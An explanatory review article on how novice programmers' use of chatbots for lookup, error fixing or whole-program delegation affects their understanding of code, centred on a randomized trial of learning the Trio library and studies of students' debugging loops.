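# Chatbots for Lookup, Error Fixing or Whole Programs: Effects on Novice Programmers' Understanding of Code

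## What are the three uses of a chatbot in programming, and what counts as understanding code?

Programming means writing instructions that a computer follows exactly, but much of the work is reading code. Programmers spend between 52 and 70 percent of their maintenance time working out what existing code does, according to studies that Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen cite in *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025). Beginners have traditionally learned to read code while writing it.

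A chatbot is an AI system that answers in a chat window, so the user must copy any code into the program. A coding agent edits the user's files directly. Either can write a complete solution to a typical first-year programming exercise, so a learner can now hand in a working program without understanding it. Researchers have begun to measure how much understanding learners lose this way and which habits lead to the greatest loss.

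Researchers use "novice programmer" in two senses. Some recruit people new to programming, often from a first university course in the subject, usually called CS1. Others recruit experienced programmers and give them a language or library (a package of ready-made code) that they have never used. Results from one group may not apply to the other, because experienced programmers already know basic concepts such as loops.

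### One function, three kinds of help

Suppose a learner has written this function in Python to average a list of numbers:

```python
def average(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        total = total + n
    return total / len(numbers)
```

The loop adds up the numbers, and the last line divides the total by the length of the list, which `len` returns. For the list 2, 4, 6, the function returns 4. For an empty list, the total and the length are both 0, so Python stops with the message "ZeroDivisionError: division by zero".

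Lookup means asking a chatbot for facts, syntax or explanations and writing the code oneself. Here the learner might type "What does ZeroDivisionError mean?" and be told that the program has tried to divide by zero. The learner still has to trace the zero to the length of the list, realise that the list was empty, decide what the average of an empty list should be, and write the line that handles it.

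In error fixing, the learner gives the chatbot the faulty code or the error message and applies the repair it suggests. For example, a learner might paste in a function that averages a list of numbers but crashes when the list is empty, and ask the chatbot to fix it. The chatbot stops the crash by adding a line that returns 0 for an empty list. It has found the fault and chosen the repair, so the learner only has to check the result. If the numbers are exam marks, a student who has not yet sat an exam now has the same average as one who scored 0 on every exam. Returning `None`, Python's value for "nothing here", might be better, but a learner who pastes in the repair without reading it won't consider that choice.

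Delegation means having the AI write all or most of the program. The learner types "write a Python function that averages a list", or pastes in the assignment, and gets a complete function. If the function already handles an empty list, the learner never sees the crash. The learner can still read and test the code but doesn't have to.

The kind of reply a learner gets depends on more than what they type. In *When LLM Tutoring Responses Work*, Abrar, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026) sorted 16,851 ChatGPT replies by style. The replies went to 203 students in an advanced university course on AI, who were all past their first programming courses. The styles included bare answers, hints, step-by-step guidance, diagnoses of a bug and finished code. A student who pastes in the error from a crash, hoping for a diagnosis, may get the repaired program instead, which turns lookup into error fixing.

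Students also move between these uses within a session. In *AI-Assisted Help-Seeking Trajectories in Programming Education from an SRL-Informed Perspective* (2026), Ma, Li and colleagues reproduce a conversation in which a student in a beginners' course asked for a whole program, added two requirements missing from the first request, and then asked for the output format to be fixed. Another student in the course asked how to read in text, wrote the function without help, and then asked only whether it was right. In *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025), Rahe and Maalej gave 37 programming students monitored access to ChatGPT during an exercise. Of the 23 who used it, most eventually asked for a full solution, and students often fell into a loop of submitting incorrect generated code and asking the chatbot to fix it.

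This mixing complicates the research because experimenters can randomly assign who gets a chatbot, but participants then choose how to use it. If those who delegate later score badly, delegation may have hurt them, or weaker programmers may have been more likely to delegate.

### How often students use each

Shakiba and Chaffey (2026), in *Who Is Doing the Thinking?*, analysed 962 prompts from 105 students in a first-year software engineering course at the University of Sydney. The students kept journals of their AI conversations over ten weeks, and the analysis pooled prompts across all the AI models they used. The course assumed no programming experience, allowed students to use AI, and taught them how to use it. The other 40 of its 145 students declared that they had not used AI.

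Each prompt was sorted into one of six categories according to what the student had contributed. Delegation, in which the student forwarded the task without adding anything, made up 15.8 percent of prompts. Lookup, a question whose answer would be the same for any student, made up 25.1 percent. In another 12.4 percent, the student brought an error or other evidence from a system already built and asked for a diagnosis. The remaining prompts asked for a single component, asked for one that met stated constraints, or explored possible designs. These categories differ slightly from the three uses above because a bare "fix it" counted as delegation, so the 15.8 percent includes the least thoughtful error fixing.

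Lookup rose when the tools were new. It made up 11 percent of prompts in the fourth week, 34 percent in the sixth, when the students began building their apps, and 53 percent in the ninth. Individual students also used AI in different ways. Among the 27 who kept their journals most regularly, the median student used five of the six categories.

The study did not clearly show that students delegated more in weeks with an assessment deadline. Delegation made up 19.8 percent of prompts in those weeks and 13.3 percent in the others. But students could contribute more than one of the 962 prompts, so a few who wrote a great deal in deadline weeks could have produced the difference by themselves. Once Shakiba and Chaffey allowed for this, the odds of delegation were 1.28 times as high in deadline weeks as in other weeks, with a margin of error from 0.93 to 1.75, a range that includes no difference.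 Among the 27 regular journal-keepers, 12 delegated a larger share of their prompts in deadline weeks, eight delegated a smaller share, and seven showed no change.

The course's numbers are limited as evidence about programming for two reasons. The students built their projects in Microsoft's Power Apps, where apps are assembled largely from ready-made parts and formulas, so few of these prompts concern ordinary code. The students also chose which conversations to record. The journals were ungraded, but a student who had delegated an assignment still had some reason to leave that conversation out, so the true share of delegation may well be higher.

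Ma and colleagues used server logs instead of journals. Their students took a beginners' Python course at a Japanese national university in 2024 or 2025 and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, through the course website. The analysis covers 1,290 prompts from the 71 of 166 students who sent at least five. Debugging prompts far outnumbered all other kinds.

| Use | Shakiba and Chaffey: 962 prompts, software engineering project | Ma and colleagues: 1,290 prompts, Python exercises |
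|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 25.1% (facts and how-to questions) | 14.6% (concepts, meaning of code, examples) |
| Error fixing, roughly | 12.4% (diagnosis of the student's own system) | 67.0% (all debugging help) |
| Delegation | 15.8% (whole problem handed over) | 8.5% (code generated from a description) |
| Other | 46.8% (components, constraints, design options) | 9.9% (how to implement a feature, improving working code) |

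The 67 percent overstates error fixing in the strict sense. In half of these prompts (33.8 percent of all prompts), students shared an error message and asked what it meant, and a student who then wrote the repair unaided was using the chatbot for lookup. Another 21.4 percent were outright requests for a correction, and 11.8 percent were questions about whether the code was right. The prompt categories do not show who wrote the repair, so the real figure for error fixing is between a fifth and two thirds.

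The kind of work probably explains much of the gap between the two courses. The Python students did short, automatically marked exercises, which constantly produce errors, and could resubmit as often as they liked. The Sydney students had a project to design. In *Tracing Prompt-Level Trajectories to Understand Student Learning with AI in Programming Education*, Shao, Feijóo-García and colleagues (2026) analysed 146 submissions from an introductory Python class that had one 50-minute lecture period to complete a number-guessing game. Students could use the free version of ChatGPT or any other model. At some point 135 of them asked for the complete solution, and 119 handed in AI-written code word for word. They also had to submit a chat transcript, which may have led some students to use AI when they would otherwise have worked alone. Delegation rates vary between courses, so a figure from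 one course is a poor guide to another.

### What it means to understand code

Program comprehension is being able to say what code does, why it does it, and what would happen if someone changed it. Psychologists explain this ability using the idea of a mental model, a person's inner picture of how something works. Heinonen, Lehtelä and colleagues (2022) reviewed 187 articles on the subject in *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts*. They describe a mental model as covering what a system is and how its parts fit together, which lets people reason about, predict and explain the system's behaviour.

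Prediction is the easiest of these to illustrate. Suppose someone indents the last line of the averaging function by four more spaces, which in Python puts it inside the loop. A reader with a good mental model can say without running the code that the list 2, 4, 6 now gives two thirds, because the function returns after the first number. A very good reader will add that an empty list no longer causes a crash, because the loop has nothing to go through, so the division never happens and Python returns `None`.

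People build such models in two directions. Experienced programmers tend to start from the overall purpose and look for familiar patterns, as Qiao and colleagues describe. For example, they recognise a total divided by a length as an average before they have read the rest of the code. People new to programming have few patterns to recognise, so they work upwards from single lines.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, distinguish learning, which gives a person skills that carry over to other programs, from understanding, which lets people reason about and work with their own code. Either can exist without the other. A capable programmer who delegated the averaging function last week could write a new one in a minute and still not know whether the delegated version returns 0 or `None` for an empty list. A beginner who has worked on one program for days may be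 able to explain every line of it but not know how to approach the next assignment.

Own-code understanding is how well people understand a program they have just produced. Comprehension researchers gave it little attention until recently. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) examined a survey of 95 comprehension experiments and found none that tested people on their own code, although computing teachers had long asked students about theirs. The neglect made sense when writing a program more or less guaranteed some familiarity with it.

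Shen and Tamkin argue in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, that both kinds of understanding bear on AI safety. People who check AI-written code before it goes into use can catch its mistakes only if they can read and debug code, and those who learn to program by delegating to AI may never acquire that ability. Supervision then gets harder just as AI systems become more capable. Shen and Tamkin expect remembering exact syntax to matter less. Automated tests don't remove the need for understanding, because somebody has to think of the cases. The averaging function passes tests on ordinary lists, so a person (or another AI system) has to notice the possible division by zero and test an empty list. The argument is strongest where errors have serious consequences and a person has to answer for the result.

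### Why the kind of help might matter

Cognitive offloading means using an outside aid to reduce the mental work of a task, such as a calendar to remember an appointment. The drawback appears when the aid is no longer available. Oertel and colleagues describe three experiments by Grinschgl and co-workers, with 172 participants each, in which people who offloaded did better on the immediate task but worse on a memory test they had not expected. The loss almost vanished when participants knew about the test in advance and had to offload anyway. Offloading seems to harm memory largely by removing the reason to pay attention, so a learner who has a chatbot write a program and intends to study it may be affected less than one who intends only to submit it.

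In 1978 Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf reported that people who had to come up with a word from a cue and its first letter remembered it better than people who had only read it. Psychologists call this the generation effect. It suggests that a learner who writes the line that guards against an empty list will remember it better than one who pastes it in. But programs are very different from word pairs, so this idea needs to be tested on code.

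Software engineers use the term "cognitive debt" for the gap between how well people understand software and how well they will need to understand it for later work. A learner who saves time by delegating the averaging function to a chatbot may have to spend that time later, when the function malfunctions inside a larger program.

### How researchers measure understanding

Researchers can't measure a mental model directly, so they give people tasks that are hard to do without one. Usually the task is an unassisted test, which participants take without AI help, whether or not they had it during the earlier work.

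A concept quiz measures skill that should carry over to other programs. Shen and Tamkin wrote 14 questions on a Python library that their participants had just encountered for the first time. Most of the participants had years of programming experience. Some questions covered the ideas behind the library's features, and others required participants to read code or find the error in it.

In an output prediction task, students say what a piece of code will return for a given input. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) used this task in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* with 32 CS1 students, who read functions written by Code Llama, Meta's code-writing model. Finding bugs takes more knowledge than most beginners have, and typed answers are harder to guess than multiple-choice ones. One of the functions should reverse each word in a list and then sort the list, so that "cat", "dog" becomes "god",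 "tac". A faulty version reverses the words again after sorting and returns "dog", "cat", which only a student who follows each step will predict.

The most basic test of whether students understand their own code is whether they can recall it. Balepur and colleagues had 54 computer science students build a small web game with a coding agent or a chatbot, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They then asked each student which functions their code contained and which of two equivalent snippets came from it. They also asked what a snippet was for and how the website would behave if the snippet changed.

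The same students also had to extend their program by adding a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. Of the tasks, extension is closest to what professional programmers do. Its results are also the hardest to interpret, because students who start with a better program have less to repair before adding anything.

A mutation is a small fault that an experimenter plants in working code to see whether a reader finds it. Oertel and colleagues planted faults in Java code that their 35 participants, a mix of students, academics and professional developers, had written alone or with Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A mutation might make the averaging function divide by the length minus one. The code would still run, but for 2, 4, 6 it would return 6, a believable answer, instead of 4.

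These measures are not equally good. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) had five senior software engineers agree on a ranking of eight pieces of code by difficulty, then compared that ranking with 14 measures taken from 44 computer science students. The time students took to answer questions about inputs and outputs matched the experts' ranking best. Results from questions about syntax, such as how many loops the code contains, barely correlated with the ranking or correlated in the wrong direction. The study covered only eight pieces of code, and it ranked the code rather than the people reading it. Still, it gives some reason to trust tests of what code does more than tests of what it looks like, and some recall questions are closer to the second kind.

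To compare results from such different tests, researchers often report Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of scores within the groups:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

If one group averages 68 points, the other 60, and the standard deviation is 16, then d is 0.5. By convention, a d of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. With bell-shaped scores, a d of 0.5 means that about 69 percent of the better group score above the other group's average, so the groups overlap a lot even when the effect is medium. Small experiments also estimate d imprecisely. With 26 people in each group, a measured d of 0.5 has a 95 percent margin of error of roughly plus or minus 0.55, a range that runs from no effect to a very large one.

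## What did a randomized trial of learning a new library find about each use?

Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library, and randomly assigned 26 of them to work with an AI assistant. Everyone then took the same quiz without AI. Because the assignment was random, a clear gap between the two groups' scores is probably due to the assistant. People who only asked the assistant questions scored far better than those who had it write all the code, but how people used it was not randomly assigned.

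### What the participants had to learn

Trio lets a program do several things at once, a style called asynchronous programming. Trio's *Tutorial* gives the example of a program that fetches many web pages. An ordinary Python program waits for each page to arrive before it requests the next, so it spends most of its time idle. With Trio, it can request the second page while it waits for the first, much as a single cook chops vegetables while the rice boils.

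The first of the trial's two tasks was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. A program of that kind might look like this:

```python
import trio

async def timer():
    for second in range(1, 4):
        await trio.sleep(1)
        print(second)

async def delayed_hello():
    await trio.sleep(2.1)
    print("Hello World!")

async def main():
    async with trio.open_nursery() as nursery:
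        nursery.start_soon(timer)
        nursery.start_soon(delayed_hello)

trio.run(main)
```

`async def` marks a function that can pause, and `await` marks a point where it may pause and let something else run. The "nursery" starts both functions and makes the program wait until both have finished. The program prints 1, 2, "Hello World!" and 3, and takes about three seconds. If the two functions ran one after the other, it would take 5.1 seconds.

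If the programmer forgets the `await` inside `delayed_hello`, Python skips the pause, prints "Hello World!" immediately, and warns that the coroutine `sleep` "was never awaited". (A coroutine is a function call that Python has prepared but not yet run.) If the programmer writes `start_soon(timer())` where Trio needs `start_soon(timer)`, the extra brackets pass a coroutine instead of the function, and the program fails with a TypeError. The programmer has to learn what `await` does to make sense of either message. Someone who has only seen the correct program doesn't have this reason to learn it.

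The second task was to write a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Participants had to learn how Trio deals with errors and how functions running at the same time can store their results.

### Who took part, and under what conditions

Shen and Tamkin recruited participants through a crowd-work platform and paid each $150. Participants needed more than a year of Python experience, had to write it at least once a week, and had to have tried AI coding assistants a few times. They counted as novices only because Trio was new to them. Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for seven years or more, and only four for three years or less. Thirty-eight had already used asyncio, Python's built-in library for the same kind of work as Trio.

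Press coverage such as InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* nevertheless describes the participants as junior engineers, and Anthropic's own post, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), calls them "mostly junior". Someone can have coded for years and still hold a junior job, so both descriptions could be true of some participants. But the results concern experienced programmers learning an unfamiliar library, not CS1 students.

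Each session began with a ten-minute warm-up in ordinary Python, which everyone did without AI. Participants then had 35 minutes for the two Trio tasks and 25 minutes for the quiz. Both groups got instructions, starter code, a short explanation of the Trio concepts involved, and web search. The AI group also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and would write a full, correct solution to either task on request.

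The quiz had 14 questions on seven Trio concepts, worth 27 points in total. Shen and Tamkin left out code-writing questions because they didn't want syntax errors to lower scores.

Participants knew a quiz would follow, but they were told to finish the tasks as fast as they could and were paid the same whatever they scored. These conditions gave them little reason to learn and were more like a deadline at work than a course.

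### The average effect

According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67 percent. Shen and Tamkin report a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, although they also describe it as 17 percent. The chart in Anthropic's post shows the group without AI at about 65 percent, which fits the 15-point gap.

Cohen's d is 0.738, close to a large effect, with p = 0.01. If the assistant made no difference, a gap at least this big would turn up in about one trial in a hundred. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. With 26 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2, a small effect, to 1.3, a very large one.

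Random assignment can still leave small groups unequal. On a five-question test of asynchronous programming before the trial, six people in the group without AI got full marks, compared with three in the AI group. But the AI group finished the warm-up faster, in 6.5 minutes on average compared with 8. When Shen and Tamkin adjusted for warm-up time, the effect size d barely changed, to 0.725. Chance differences of this size are unlikely to explain the whole gap between the groups.

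The AI group saved little time in exchange. It took about 23 minutes to do the tasks and the other group took about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391). But all 26 people with the assistant finished the second task, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time. Because the 35-minute limit capped the slowest times, the true time saving may be somewhat larger than two minutes.

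The saving was small partly because asking takes time. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes composing queries, and a single query could take up to six. Copying out the answers took time too. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke calculated that AI users were about 25 percent faster when he excluded people who retyped the assistant's code by hand. Because he removed the slowest way of using the assistant after the fact, his figure is an estimate of what a faster user might save, not the average saving in the trial.

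The gap in quiz scores was widest on the debugging questions, where people had to find and explain a fault, and narrowest on code reading. This ranking is tentative because Shen and Tamkin did not plan the breakdown in advance and the quiz had only 14 questions. It makes sense, though, because both groups spent the session looking at Trio code, whether their own or the assistant's, but the group without AI got far more practice at working out why such code fails.

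People in the AI group seem to have noticed what they missed. They found the tasks easier than the group without AI did but rated their own learning lower. Both groups found the quiz about equally hard. One person in the AI group wrote afterwards, "I feel like I got lazy," and said they would have read the introduction to Trio more closely without the assistant.

### Errors met and code retyped

Shen and Tamkin counted every error message in the screen recordings. The median was three errors among participants without AI and one among those with it. Twelve participants completed both tasks without an error, and ten of them had the AI assistant.

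Many of the errors were trivial, such as a misspelt variable name. But the group without AI also ran into many more errors specific to Trio, including the warning about a missing `await` and the TypeError from passing a coroutine. The quiz tested the ideas behind both. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people learned Trio partly by running into these errors and fixing them without help.

This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it directly. It did not control how many errors people encountered, and the groups also differed in other ways. For example, people without the assistant spent more time actively writing code.

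In the recordings, nine participants pasted the assistant's code into their programs, nine typed it out by hand, four did some of each, and four mostly wrote their own. Those who typed it out took about as long as the people with no AI but did no better on the quiz than those who pasted it.

Retyping code showed no clear benefit in the trial. The generation effect, the memory advantage of coming up with something oneself, suggests why. Someone who retypes a finished line has to look at every character but doesn't have to decide what the line should be. With nine people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it gives no reason to recommend retyping.

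### Six ways of using the assistant

Scores varied more in the AI group than in the other, which suggests the assistant affected people differently. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six patterns of use, based on what each person asked, how often they asked, and how much code they wrote themselves.

| Pattern | What participants did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
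|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the assistant write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only conceptual questions and fixed errors unaided | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| AI delegation | Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
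| Progressive reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative AI debugging | Repeatedly had the assistant check or repair code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Three of these patterns match the three uses of a chatbot fairly closely. The seven people who used the assistant for conceptual inquiry, which is lookup, averaged 65 percent. The four who delegated everything averaged 39 percent and finished first, but only two and a half minutes ahead of the lookup group. The four who relied on the assistant for debugging, which is roughly error fixing, averaged 24 percent and were the slowest.

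The lookup score is only two percentage points below the 67 percent scored by the group without AI, or about half a point on the 27-point quiz. But seven people are too few to show that lookup doesn't lower scores. Even if their scores varied no more than those of the group without AI, the margin of error on the comparison would be about 14 percentage points either way. Lookup could have lowered these participants' scores almost as much as the assistant lowered the AI group's scores on average, or it could have raised them.

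The top row is the most surprising, because these two people had the assistant write their code and still scored 86 percent. Their score suggests that delegation does no harm to someone who then studies the result, though two people are too few to establish that, and either may already have known a good deal about asynchronous programming. The three who asked for code and explanation together scored 68 percent, which offers a little more support.

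A few people asked the chatbot questions during the first task, then had it do the second for them. Shen and Tamkin attribute their low scores largely to a poor grasp of the second task's concepts. The group is small but perhaps informative, because the same people did both tasks, so general ability can't explain why they learned less from the second. However, the second task may have been harder, which may be why they stopped trying to do it themselves.

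### Did the way of asking cause the difference?

The study did not assign participants to a pattern, and Anthropic acknowledges that the analysis does not establish that the patterns caused the scores. Prior knowledge evidently affected both how people worked and what they scored. A programmer who knows asyncio well may need only a conceptual question or two to start using Trio, and would do well on the quiz regardless. Someone who is lost is more likely to ask for the whole solution, or to keep asking why the code won't run. Shen and Tamkin noticed that within each group, people who spent longer actively coding scored lower, which they attributed to experienced programmers needing less time and knowing more to begin with.

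The twelve people in the three high-scoring patterns averaged 69 percent, and the twelve in the three low-scoring patterns averaged 33 percent. If the two groups were equally able, the random comparison suggests that each would have averaged about 67 percent without AI. In that case, using AI would have lowered the low scorers' average by about 34 points without lowering the high scorers' average.

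Now suppose the opposite, that the high scorers were the twelve who would have done best without the assistant. Scores in the group without AI had a standard deviation of roughly 17 points, so if they followed a bell curve, the better half of that group averaged about 81 percent and the weaker half about 53. On this assumption, the assistant lowered the high scorers' results by 12 points and the low scorers' by 20.

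The truth probably lies somewhere between the two assumptions. This is rough arithmetic on small groups, but readers of the trial often combine two claims that it doesn't support equally. It seems fairly safe to say that people who handed over the work learned less as a result, because they come out well behind on either assumption. We can conclude that people who asked questions lost nothing only if they were no better than the rest to start with, and nobody knows whether they were.

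To find out, researchers would have to assign each group a way of using the assistant. For example, one group could get an assistant that only answers conceptual questions, and another could get one that only writes code.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a similar split outside programming. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and allowed some of them to use AI. Gains lasted a week for students who used it as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. As in the Trio trial, students chose how to use the AI, which weakens this comparison. Access to AI raised test scores on average, the opposite of the Trio result. One difference is that these students knew learning was their main task and that their pay depended on how well they did.

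### How much the trial says about error fixing

The 24 percent for repeated AI debugging is the most striking number in the table, but it has the least evidence behind it. Participants sent 79 requests for explanation and 51 for code, but only nine about debugging, including requests to confirm that working code was right. The four people in the debugging pattern sent between five and 15 queries each, or at least 20 in total, so more than half of their queries must have been about something other than debugging.

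Shen and Tamkin also found that participants with a larger share of debugging queries tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.41, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one; p = 0.043). But at most nine people can have made the nine debugging queries, so the great majority of participants had a share of zero, and a few struggling people could produce a correlation like this. It is also especially unclear whether asking for debugging help lowered scores, because people ask for help with errors when they have already got something wrong.

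The blog post *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* also objects that if errors teach, the people who spent longest going back and forth over faulty code should have learned the most, but they learned the least. The explanation could still hold if people learn from resolving errors and not merely from seeing them. The people who asked only conceptual questions also met many errors, resolved them unaided, and scored 65 percent. This contrast is consistent with the assistant taking over the useful part of the work, but it comes from comparing groups of four and seven people.

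### What the pilots revealed

Before the main trial, Shen and Tamkin ran four pilots with 186 people, and the first two failed because participants cheated. In the first, with 39 people, 35 percent of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, copying the instructions into a chatbot and pasting the results back. In the second, with 107 people, about a quarter still did so after explicit warnings. Some also used AI on the quiz.

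The researchers then moved to another platform where they could record screens, and used the recordings to confirm that people without the assistant were following the rules. Using AI against the rules makes the two groups more alike, which tends to hide any harm from AI. Experiments that only ask people not to use a chatbot, especially online, may therefore understate that harm.

In the third pilot, participants scrolled between quiz questions and found answers to one in the code of another, so the main trial put the questions on separate pages. In the fourth pilot, only 60 percent of people without AI finished both tasks, compared with 90 percent of people with it, and many of those who didn't finish got stuck on ordinary Python syntax. The gap in quiz scores was very large (d = 1.7), but with 20 participants that figure was probably inflated. Shen and Tamkin planned the main trial around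 an effect half as large and added syntax hints to the instructions.

*Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* treats this episode as evidence that the comparison was unfair. Programmers normally work in editors that complete code and catch slips as they type, and the browser-based platform apparently did neither. The review argues that only the AI group had a substitute for those tools, so the trial can't show whether AI impairs learning. The objection is strongest for the timings, since a clumsy editor slows people down. It is harder to see why worse tools and more stress would raise the other group's quiz scores, unless the extra struggle taught them something. If it did, the gap in scores might well be smaller among people using their usual editors.

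### The limits of one hour with one library

Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks. sicpers.info's *Opinionated Read*, another critical blog post, objects that immediate recall is a poor measure of skill and asks what the results would have been a day or a week later. The gap might fade if everyone soon forgot the details, or widen if knowledge from solving problems lasts longer. Shen and Tamkin share the concern, since skills form over months or years and they measured one hour. Some later evidence suggests that the gap persists. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), an experiment with 55 students, the group without AI scored higher both straight after the session and on a later repeat of the quiz.

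According to the same blog post, the results for the least experienced participants suggest that AI made them faster without reducing their learning. Only four participants had one to three years of experience, two in each group by the paper's count, so the trial can't support any conclusion about them.

Goedecke argues that even if the loss is real, someone who learns less from each task but completes more tasks may learn as much overall. That could be true in a job where there is always more varied work to do. In this trial, however, the assistant saved only about two minutes out of 25, which is far too little time for extra practice to make up for learning a quarter less.

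Shen and Tamkin list several other limitations. Participants did not need Trio for a job, so they may have cared less about learning it than an employee would. The researchers did not measure participants' skill at prompting. A quiz may give different results than a second programming task would. No group got help from another person, so some of the loss may come from getting any help, not from AI in particular.

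The trial also used GPT-4o, which Goedecke already considered dated when the trial was published. This probably matters little for delegation, because GPT-4o could already solve both tasks. It may matter more for lookup, since a better model might give clearer explanations or include them without being asked. The use of a chat window is a larger limitation. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce people's understanding more, because people using an agent don't even have to compose questions. Balepur and colleagues have since tested an agent.

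## What does a learner miss when a chatbot fixes the errors?

In the Trio trial, the participants who repeatedly used AI to debug scored 24 percent, but there were only four of them. Studies of errors themselves provide more evidence, and most of them recruited beginners.

### Five steps from crash to repair

Suppose a learner uses the averaging function in a program that reads exam marks from the keyboard:

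```python
marks = input("Marks: ").split()
print("Average:", average(marks))
print("Highest:", max(marks))
```

The learner types `85 9 70`, and Python stops with "TypeError: unsupported operand type(s) for +: 'int' and 'str'". The message points to the line `total = total + n` inside the function.

A learner working alone would start by reproducing the fault, perhaps with a single mark. The program still crashes, so the number of marks doesn't matter. The next step is to locate the fault. The line in the error message is correct, so the learner has to trace where `n` comes from. Printing `marks` shows `['85', '9', '70']`, and the quotation marks mean that the marks are text. This suggests the hypothesis that `input` returns text and `split` cuts it up without turning the pieces into numbers. To test this, the learner replaces the first line with `marks = [85, 9, 70]`, and the program works.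 The repair is to convert each mark to a number as the program reads it.

Suppose the learner pastes only the function and the error message into a chatbot. The chatbot will probably change the faulty line to `total = total + float(n)`, which converts each mark just before adding it. The program no longer crashes, and the average is correct. But `marks` still contains text, which Python compares character by character, so the program reports 9 as the highest mark.

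A learner who pastes in the whole program will probably get a better fix, because a good chatbot will find where the text came from. The program will then be correct, but the learner may still not know that `input` returns text, and can make the same mistake in the next program.

| Step | Learner pastes in the error and applies the repair | Learner asks only what the message means |
|---|---|---|
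| Reproduce the fault | Has seen the crash once | Still has to do it |
| Locate it | Chatbot does it | Still has to do it, knowing that some value is text |
| Form a hypothesis | Chatbot does it | Has to work out how the text got there |
| Test the hypothesis | Runs the repaired program to see if the crash has gone | Still has to do it |
| Repair the fault | Chatbot does it | Still has to do it |

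### Stuck in a loop of repairs

The exercise that Rahe and Maalej gave their 37 students happened to separate some of these steps. The students, who were in the first semester of a Java course at the University of Hamburg in late 2023, received a class called `Dog` that in one situation tried to use an object that didn't exist. Java reports this error as a NullPointerException. The students first had to write code that triggered the error, which meant locating and reproducing the fault. Then they had to repair it by adding the missing check.

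Rahe and Maalej designed the first problem so that GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind their chatbot, would usually fail. Seven of the 80 solutions it generated for that problem were correct, compared with ten of 13 for the repair.

Students who used the chatbot waited about six minutes on average before their first prompt, and none submitted AI-written code as their first attempt. Once they were stuck, though, 17 of the 23 chatbot users submitted a wrong answer, asked the chatbot for code, and then submitted another wrong answer. This sequence occurred 49 times in total. Requests to fix code that didn't work were the most common type of prompt, although two students who sent 13 each account for part of that.

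Nearly all the generated solutions came with an explanation, but students rarely acted on it. Rahe and Maalej compared students' submissions before and after a reply that contained code. The new submission was functionally the same as the chatbot's code in 54 percent of cases, and students changed something because of the written explanation in only 2.5 percent. Students asked why a generated answer was wrong in just two prompts during the experiment.

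One student received a correct solution, but it contained the Java keyword `static`, which the course hadn't covered and the automatic marker rejected. The chatbot removed the keyword. The student copied only the body of the new version, left the old first line in place, and repeatedly told the chatbot that the error was still there. The marker accepted a solution nine minutes after the chatbot first gave a correct one. Another student gave up after the chatbot said the faulty class was correct, and concluded that the experiment was a trick.

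Of the 37 students, 23 solved both problems. Chatbot users finished less often than the others, but the difference could be due to chance, and the students who turned to the chatbot may already have been stuck. Rahe and Maalej observed how students behaved when a chatbot kept failing. They did not test what anyone understood afterwards, so their experiment provides little evidence about what students learn when a chatbot succeeds.

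Current models are far better than GPT-3.5 and would probably solve this exercise at once, but harder assignments can still lead to the same loop. *Slot Machine Programming and the Hidden Curriculum*, an October 2026 blog post by the university teacher Michael Hilton, describes a student who came to his office with an assignment that wouldn't work. When Hilton asked what the student had tried, the student replied, "I tried Claude, I tried Gemini, and I tried ChatGPT."

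Hilton uses the term "slot machine programming" for putting the same prompt to one AI system after another in the hope that the next answer will be right. He says he sees it more and more, but this is one teacher's observation, with no count of how many students do it. He doesn't think laziness explains it, because some of these students work harder than their classmates and still make no progress.

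Repeatedly asking a chatbot for a fix occasionally works, which is part of the attraction. If each solution in the Hamburg experiment had had an independent chance of about 9 percent of being right, a student would have had roughly even odds of getting a correct one within eight tries. But that student would know no more about the bug on the eighth try than on the first, whereas someone who tests a hypothesis that fails has at least ruled something out.

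Hilton also worries that students miss out on practice even before an error appears. Nobody can write hundreds of lines by hand at once, so students used to build programs in pieces, even if no one had taught them to. Someone who runs a program after every ten lines can guess that a new fault is in the last ten. A student who generates the whole program with one prompt has to search all of it, often without having practised on anything smaller.

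### Finishing the program and overrating the work

Students who get a program working can still misunderstand how they did it. Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024), in *The Widening Gap*, observed 21 CS1 students at a small American university as they wrote a C++ program that reports whether a user has entered more positive or more negative numbers. The students could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. They thought aloud while the researchers tracked their eye movements.

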